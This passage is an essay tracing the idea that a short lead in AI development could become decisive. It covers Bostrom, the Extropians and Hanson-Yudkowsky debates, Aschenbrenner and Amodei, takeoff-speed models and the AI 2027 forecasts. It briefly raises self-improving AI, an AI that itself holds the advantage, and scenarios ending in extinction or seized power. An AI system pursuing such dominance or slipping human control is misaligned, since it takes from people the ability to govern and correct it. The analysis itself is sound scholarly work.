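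Nine years later the argument was almost entirely about AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked whether an intelligence explosion could put one project so far ahead that it could dictate the future. Nanotechnology was now mainly something a superintelligence might invent. Assemblers had made little visible progress, while machine learning was improving fast. The argument's logic also supported the change. Feynman had agreed in 1997 that if superintelligence came first, nanotechnology would mature almost at once, so anyone who expected superintelligence first no longer had to defend a timetable for assemblers.

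The change did away with Feynman's ladder of materials, but his objection to it still applied. In an endnote, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would excel at designing and modelling new structures, but conceded that its advantage might depend on access to laboratory equipment wherever design cannot replace experiment. Feynman had said much the same when he wrote that reality always holds surprises. In another endnote, Bostrom admitted a new weakness, which is that a seed AI is software, so a thief could carry it away on a portable memory device.

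It also became less clear who would hold the advantage. In Bostrom's chapter the leader is sometimes a team of people and sometimes the AI system itself. When later papers advise a government to be first, most assume that the team stays in charge.

### From lead time to the number of winners

In chapter 5 of the book, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". He argued that whether any project gains one depends mostly on how far it is ahead of the second project and how long the takeoff lasts. To estimate the size of that lead, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

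| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 (a partial version) or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
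| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. That is longer than a fast takeoff, which he expected to take hours, days or weeks, and shorter than a slow one. But three of the six gaps are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. If a takeoff lasted one year, the second project would have started before the first finished in half of these races. Six races between the same two states are also a small sample, and in many of them the follower had help from spies or published information.

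He thought large software projects might be a closer comparison, but they are hard to date because developers release them in instalments. The closest example he found was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics discovered two of its most important ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s. So a state can keep a mathematical secret for some years, at least when few others are looking for it.

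Comparing the two durations gives a first answer. In a fast takeoff, the leading project has almost certainly finished before any other begins. In a slow one, several projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead. A takeoff of medium length could go either way, so Bostrom added a further step for this case. Suppose an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching what he called the crossover, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three months on the rest. A project with a six-month lead becomes superintelligent in month 12, while its rival, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15.

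Bostrom had made this point about design cycles to the Extropians in August 1997. In the book he compared the race to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap between them widens as the first goes over the top. He also gave the lead a plausible length, which nobody on the list had tried to do. The argument still has the same weakness, because the example works only if most of the progress comes in a rush at the end. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for years about whether it would.

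Bostrom had also accepted some of his critics' points about catch-up. He agreed that imitation by rivals works against a leader, and that a government might tax, break up or seize the leading project. But he thought a follower could fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist who drops out of the slipstream, because the leader's newest methods would no longer work on the follower's older systems. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

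The objection that others would catch up with the leader returned within months. In October 2014, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of a weekly reading group on the website LessWrong, included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least a country or a wartime coalition, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Damien Sullivan had made the core of this argument on the Extropians list in 1997.

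One reader objected to Christiano that a project need not outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated. But he accepted that very fast gains in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He was therefore closer to Bostrom than his opening suggests, and they disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump was.

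### Aschenbrenner's race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the argument into a policy for the United States. He made the case for being first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought this progress would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. He also assumed that China could compete, because it could build power plants faster than the United States and, unless American laboratories improved their security, steal the algorithms.

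Aschenbrenner expected a lead of "a year or two or three" to be decisive, and cited the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence. The American-led coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner didn't spell out the arithmetic, but at the rate he assumed, a century of progress in ten years, a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's 20 to 30. A lead of one year equals only about ten, unless progress is faster than he assumed. He thought a lead of mere months could be enough if the intelligence explosion was rapid.

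The lead was also meant to buy time for safety. Aschenbrenner imagined the leader stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems. It would not dare to stop if its lead were only two months. He hoped an alliance of democracies would then use its position to impose safety rules and stop the spread of dangerous weapons, as the United States had done with nuclear technology. He dismissed an arms-control treaty between equals because either side could too easily break out and race ahead.

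These uses of a lead compete. A country that is 12 months ahead and uses six of those months for safety has six left for dominance. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead because he saw that safety would use up part of it. But deciding to race for a large lead might also make the rival race harder, which would shrink the lead.

The plan is close to Drexler's 1986 plan for a leading force of democracies, and even closer to the coalition Bostrom described on the Extropians list. The likely outsiders, rogue states and China, are also the same.

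The case for racing moved quickly into official and academic settings. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) first. In an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson urged the military to help the "Free World" win the AGI race while averting the existential risks the winner would still face. Aalborg University in Denmark required Aschenbrenner's essay in a course on AI governance and described it as among the most hawkish mainstream views.

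### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more guarded case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by moving fast and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that joined its side. The lead was meant to make joining more attractive than resisting.

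Amodei's reasoning about time is clearer in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he wrote in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, but Amodei did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Because AI can help make better AI, that temporary lead might become "a durable advantage".

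Amodei didn't say how long a lead would have to be, but he estimated the existing one, judging that DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older. He was confident in export controls because smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hiding a hundred billion dollars' worth is much harder. In a footnote, he said the aim was to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that they should still have the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

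He returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that selling it such chips in the critical period would be a serious mistake. He also wanted limits on the winners, arguing that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He named AI companies, including his own, among those who might misuse such power. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from the controls he recommends. That is a reason to check his premises, though the same could be said of chip makers who oppose the controls.

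Amodei's unipolar case depends entirely on the move from "temporary" to "durable", and he claimed only that this move was possible. His bipolar case requires less, because if China would win from parity, as he feared, the United States has a reason to stay ahead even if nobody ever gets a decisive strategic advantage.

### Dominance without a takeoff

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It resembles the old argument mostly in vocabulary. The plan assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It does not assume a particular lead time or mention a point at which the race ends. It encourages American open-weight models and the export of complete American systems, including chips, to allies, and it treats slow adoption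 by large organisations as a bottleneck.

Parts of the plan would be reckless if the administration expected a decisive strategic advantage, since publishing a model's parameters gives followers much of what they need. They make sense if the goal is for everyone to build on American products. David Sacks, one of the officials who signed the plan's introduction, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels. The plan is therefore about first-mover advantage, although it keeps tighter chip controls that fit the theory of decisive strategic advantage better.

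In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander had already complained about people who mix the two. He argued that if AI is like electricity, cars or stealth bombers, a country that comes second can steal the technology and catch up. If AI is different enough that coming second is fatal, it is also different enough that everyone should worry about controlling it. In his view, people who tell others to win the race and forget about safety treat AI as different when they argue for racing but as ordinary when they dismiss safety. The plan's defenders could answer, correctly, that being first in an ordinary technology still pays through sales and standards, but this is a much better argument for spending money on AI than for taking risks with it.

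### Inherited, or thought of again?

The claim that whoever first builds a superhuman machine will rule is older than the forums. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, quotes an early version in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas posted in March 2012. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that building such a machine would take a major national effort, and that a nation that had paid for one would let it make major decisions to get the most from it. Cade thought any great power led this way would quickly rise to "world domination", so the others would have to do the same or submit. Cade expected the process to end in a single central authority over the whole Earth.

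A later writer who says that the winner takes all may therefore have read the Extropians, Cade, or a novel, or may just have thought about atomic bombs. Forum members added conditions to the claim by asking how a lead in months compares with the gap between generations, whether a leader can hide, and how far defence lags behind attack. A text that uses those conditions is more likely to derive from the forums.

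*Superintelligence* (2014) passes that test easily, and its acknowledgements confirm the link. Bostrom thanks Drexler, Hall, Hanson, Pearce, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who had all been part of the old circle. He also thanks Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Although the book is the mailing lists' main successor, it also draws on other traditions. The notes to chapter 5 cite economists on patent races and the theory of the firm, and scholars of arms races.

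Aschenbrenner probably drew on the older argument, though mostly indirectly. He thanks Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom had thanked for especially detailed comments, and he had earlier written a paper for an Oxford research institute on "existential risk", which is Bostrom's term. His argument about compressed progress also repeats the old one about design cycles. His examples, however, come from military history, and he took his model for controlling the technology from nuclear policy.

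The evidence linking Amodei to Bostrom is thinner. Amodei wrote that a temporary lead could be "parlayed" into a durable one, and Bostrom had written that a leader could "parlay" its lead into permanent control, but the word is common in American English, so this may be a coincidence. Amodei credited his coalition strategy to a forthcoming paper by RAND, the research organisation that did much of the American thinking about nuclear war. He avoids the term AGI because of its science-fiction associations.

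Other writers name their source. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* starts from Bostrom's definition and breaks the American case for racing China into separate premises. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reported hearing people reject "the original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm" of one AI that improves itself alone and wins. They expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Kokotajlo thought a leader might still win in such a world.

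Much strategy writing owes little to the forums. Trager's *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) builds on the work of political scientists such as Robert Jervis and of Thomas Schelling, the economist of nuclear deterrence, and studies what happens when states racing for a technology have incomplete information. Trager gives "advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or nanotechnology" as examples of what states might race for. Bostrom had earlier paired the same two technologies, so the examples may be a small trace of the forums.

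Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when a state will use a dangerous technology before learning to make it safe, a question the 1997 debate barely touched. They found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. The theory comes from international relations, but the research centre that published the paper began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the paper's origins can look different depending on whether one traces ideas or careers.

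The political scientist Jeffrey Ding builds his theory from the history of industrial revolutions. On the national security side, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a summary of the former Google chief executive's views, treats 2025 to 2030 as the period in which the United States must secure its dominance, citing alliances, rival states and American political paralysis. Schmidt later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal for deterring states from seizing such an advantage. Reasoning from the Cold War can evidently lead to much the same conclusion as reasoning from nanotechnology.

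### Does the origin matter?

Historians and sociologists have begun to study this lineage, and they disagree about how to interpret it. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021), Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, followed transhumanists from the Extropians' hopes of unlimited growth to a later preoccupation with threats to human survival. Bostrom's papers fit that shift well. The later transhumanists wrote about the same technologies as the Extropians but called for more governance, whereas the Extropians had wanted less.

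Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how such ideas spread. Their paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describes overlapping communities that sustain one another through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. Muehlhauser, for example, went from the Singularity Institute to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and policy. This account explains how a small group could have so much influence, but it would explain the spread of a correct idea as well as a mistaken one.

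In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their vision of utopia drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test.

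Eli Sennesh and James Hughes argued that an earlier version of the thesis resembled a conspiracy theory because it treated people who disagree about politics and AI as one movement. Hughes had led the World Transhumanist Association and was defending his own side, but the disagreements are real. The Extropians wanted almost no government, while Aschenbrenner wants a national project. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who belong to the same small community, disagreed about whether one project could win.

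Where an idea comes from does not settle whether it is true. Whether a six-month lead in AI would let one country disarm another does not depend on what anyone on the Extropians list believed about eugenics or taxes. Gebru and Torres's case for testable systems does not depend on the history of these ideas either.

The argument's origin affects how much weight to give to agreement about it. When the timeline appeared, the programmer Wei Dai, who was about to put a searchable copy of the Extropians archive online, doubted that finding out who thought of what first was worth the effort. Muehlhauser, who posted on the site as lukeprog, answered that history helps to show how often people reach conclusions about AI risk independently. If Bostrom, Shulman and Aschenbrenner all think that a short lead could be decisive, their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions would, because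 they read and advised one another or had friends in common. Cade reached his view independently in 1966, and perhaps some of the political scientists did too. But most of the political scientists assume that the technology would bring a sudden gain in power and then work out how states would behave, so they add little evidence that such a gain would occur.

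## Can a short lead grow into a large one?

Bostrom's point about design cycles was that the same lead in months becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. This left open whether AI progress would speed up enough to make a short lead dangerous, and whether it would do so inside one project. Yudkowsky was sure that both would happen. In September 1998, Hanson spent ten days in the debate on the Extropians list trying to get him to explain why.

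### The exchange of September 1998

Yudkowsky described a seed AI in terms of its power (the hardware it runs on), its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware) and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent program is better at rewriting its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. He supposed there is a "Transcend Point", after which each gain in intelligence produces another at least as large. The process could then continue on fixed hardware. He thought human history was no guide to this process, because evolution shaped human brains from outside, whereas a seed AI would use its intelligence to redesign that same intelligence.

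Hanson (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, replied on 8 September that people have been improving themselves for a very long time, and he drew three lessons from that history. Smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together rather than each creature improving itself alone. Big, easy improvements are rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements when nothing else had.

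Two of these lessons are about how fast AI would improve. The lesson about social growth applies directly to dominance, because a leader that gets most of its improvements from everyone else cannot get far ahead of them.

Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the thing and was describing how he thought it would work. He saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many useless failures, or "breakthroughs and bottlenecks". Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity* that, if so, somebody should be able to write the half-dozen big insights on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky had counted EURISKO, a program that discovered new rules of thumb, among the big wins. Hanson pointed out that its author, Douglas Lenat, had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect huge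 numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about how AI would develop. Lenat's Cyc project, a collection of small facts, did not lead to general AI. Most of the progress came from neural networks, which were also on Yudkowsky's list of wins. But the page that Hanson asked for would not be enough to build a leading model today. That also takes enormous computing power and many small engineering improvements found by thousands of people.

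Hanson accepted that growth had sped up sharply before and might do so again. But he said the jumps had been in growth rates, not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He saw nothing in this record to support "AI gods in a few weeks".

On 17 September Hanson listed the analogies he would consider, from the growth of cities to the domestication of animals, and asked Yudkowsky either to choose some or to state his theory concisely. Yudkowsky replied in one sentence that an intelligence about five times human would very quickly reach nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. He added that the reasons for believing this could be understood only with technical knowledge. The next day Hanson objected that "X times human" had no clear meaning, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring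 intelligence by the income a thinker can command, and asked what Yudkowsky meant by "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also asked why, if so many experts believed in explosive growth, he could find no published, edited analysis in favour of it.

Hanson had the stronger argument, because Yudkowsky had a hypothesis but no way yet to estimate anything in it. However, none of Hanson's analogies included a mind that could copy itself or change how it works. Hanson replied that cultures also change themselves by choosing what to teach the young, but this leaves the brains of the young unchanged.

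Six months later, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, another subscriber, Brown (1999), argued that the number of winners depends on how hard it is to enhance intelligence. If it is so easy that a seed AI can quickly become a Power (the list's word for a superintelligent being) by itself, the AI will have gone beyond nanotechnology before anyone notices. If it is not that easy, "then there is never going to be a single Power", and a society of different transhuman minds will improve itself as a group. Brown was cheerful about both outcomes, but the argument is also useful to people who are not, because researchers might be able to measure how hard it is to enhance intelligence.

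### One team or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the same question in late 2008, this time on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools sometimes improve one another, but he said that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

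Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea.

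Hanson then listed what makes the best competitor much better than the second best. The gap tends to be large when competitors differ in resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be small when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they buy from one another. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out all others, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

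Yudkowsky agreed with all of Hanson's factors and added several, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. This is a good reply about Engelbart, because his mouse made his researchers faster at editing text but no better at having ideas. An AI that does research has far more recursivity than a mouse. But Hanson's other factors still apply, since today's leading laboratories buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

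*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) was an attempt to supply the published analysis Hanson had asked for fifteen years earlier. Yudkowsky's own institute published it, and he presented the central question as an open problem. The paper compares an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In the Chicago reactor this average, called k, was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

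So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how soon the returns arrive as well as on how large they are. An AI that rewrites its own software, or moves onto servers that already exist, gets its return quickly, but one that needs a new chip factory has to wait. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for k, the return on thought that an AI reinvests in better thinking:

- If k is below 1, the good ideas run out so fast that millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and AI hardly changes the world.
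- If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy. No single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- If k is far above 1, the first AI to get sustained returns leaves everyone else behind.

His evidence for the last possibility was that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that greater intelligence does not get drastically harder to reach. He called this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, and natural selection is a poor guide to what engineers would find difficult. In the middle case, fast growth alone does not produce a dominant power. If an economy doubles every month, a project six months ahead of everyone would have a 64-fold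 advantage, but no project gets six months ahead if all of them grow together.

### Slow takeoff and short leads

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which became less plausible as machine learning advanced. Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) did not depend on uploads. He wrote that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That AGI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military capabilities almost as great as those of the better one. If he was right, the first group to build a superintelligence would face rivals whose AI was nearly as capable.

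People who use Christiano's term "slow takeoff" usually mean that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this "slow" growth would be 19% a year, many times the present rate. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows a weakness in this definition. AI could improve steadily while it is still too small a part of the economy to affect total output. Suppose AI starts at 1% of the economy and grows tenfold each year while everything else stays the same. Total output rises by 9% in the first year, by 83% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. Output doubles in a single year without first doubling over four years, even though AI grew at a constant rate.

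Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts challenged the idea that a slow takeoff protects against a dominant power. Like Christiano, he assumed that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and he still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be.

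Kokotajlo explained how one project could get that far ahead by imagining projects that each choose whether to publish or hoard their discoveries. Each project can use all the published discoveries but only its own hoarded ones. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of each rival, even if the others together discover much more. He did not expect leaks to speed up as much as research, because people would still be doing the leaking. The leader also would not have to reveal its methods by selling products. DeepMind, for example, had gone for years without a profit while its parent company funded it.

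If Kokotajlo was right, Brown's conditional fails, because one project might still win even if self-improvement were fairly hard and spread over many projects. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) reported a mistake in his argument that he said none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if all the projects hoard everything, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

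The leader does worse if most of its progress comes from public discoveries, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind behind both cars. Suppose the field finds one idea a month and the leader has 12 more ideas than its rival, which puts it 12 months ahead. If the field speeds up to ten ideas a month, and nearly all of them are public, the same 12 ideas give a lead of little more than five weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

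One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe," he answered, but he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. Hanson's claim that growth is social is therefore still the crucial one, but it can now be framed in terms of how much of its progress the leader makes alone and keeps to itself.

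### How r changes the gap between two labs

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI programs without additional chips. It corresponds to Yudkowsky's fast neutrons, because it does not have to wait for factories. Tom Davidson and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to say when it would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson's earlier model, which also included chips, gave about three years from AI that can do 20% of all human work, by economic value, to AI that can do all of it, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

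The newer model starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better artificial researchers, which improve the software further, but ideas also get harder to find. The parameter r measures the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software quality takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and progress slows, even though no humans are holding it back.

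In the simplest version, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.71 times as long when r is 2 and twice as long when r is 0.5. Suppose two labs have the same number of chips and follow the same curve, but one starts six months after the other. Software starts at a level of 1, and the leader's first doubling takes six months.

| Months since the leader started | r = 0.5: leader, follower | r = 1: leader, follower | r = 2: leader, follower |
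|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 12 | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 5.8, 2 |
| 18 | 4, 3 | 8, 4 | 68, 5.8 |

After 18 months, the leader's software is a third better than the follower's if r is 0.5, twice as good if r is 1, and nearly 12 times as good if r is 2. A value only slightly above 1 makes much less difference, with the leader's software about two and a half times as good at 1.2.

In every case, however, the follower is exactly six months behind, like Kokotajlo's second car. When r is high, those six months amount to more progress. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite progress after about 20 and a half months, so the software must reach some physical or mathematical limit before then. The follower reaches the same limit six months later and catches up, unless the leader has stopped it by then.

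A difference in chips can also lengthen the lead in time. If both labs start together but one has 20% more computing power for its artificial researchers, and this makes its research 20% faster, it reaches any given level in five-sixths of the time. With r at 2, it approaches the limit after about 17 months, more than three months before its rival. In practice, 20% more computing power would probably bring less than 20% more speed. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes diminishing returns to parallel labour, because many researchers working at once cannot simply replace a few working for longer. Its other main parameters are the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software.

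The main objection to these models is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A lab with a million automated programmers and a fixed number of chips could write the code for far more experiments than it can run. Feynman had made a similar objection to instant nanotechnology, that engineers have to test what they build. If chips are the bottleneck, AI would improve more slowly, and the lab with the most chips would have a better chance of leading than the lab that automated its research first.

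The usual reply is that a better researcher learns more from each experiment. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. In the model, automating more of the coding helps less and less because computing power for experiments runs short. But if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress can keep accelerating through taste alone. Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, adds that a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

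The reply shows only that a compute bottleneck wouldn't necessarily stop an intelligence explosion. In the group's simulations, some takeoffs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while others stall until the lab gets more chips. In August 2026 the group began accounting for the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from new methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

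### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its main Chinese competitor in mid-2026, and goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including the US Vice President, and that the scenario ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

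The *AI 2027* team has revised its timing several times. In December 2025 its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the team now expected AI to help less before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

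AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

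When forecasts move back by years and then forward by years within twelve months, their dates deserve little weight, because they depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing just one can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR built an alternative with eight parameters. But the November revision deserves more attention than the earlier ones because it was based on a measurement, not a new model.

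### What the measurements show

The sensitive parameter concerns METR's best-known measurement, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In its April update, the AI Futures Project estimated that this length was doubling every four to four and a half months. That rate alone doesn't show when AI will be able to do the whole job, because nobody knows what task length would be enough or whether each doubling will be easier than the last.

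For this reason the group now gives more weight to how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. Estimates of this speed-up differ widely. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found engineers working only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought these numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Their estimates were probably too high, but a constant bias would not explain so large a rise.

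In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If it doubles every three and a half months, as the Anthropic surveys suggest, the date is late 2027.

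Faster coding does not necessarily mean faster progress, since engineers may spend the time they save waiting for experiments. METR published more direct evidence in a report on 5 November 2026, after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an internal index that combines many tests, gaining about 29 points a year, up from about 15. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

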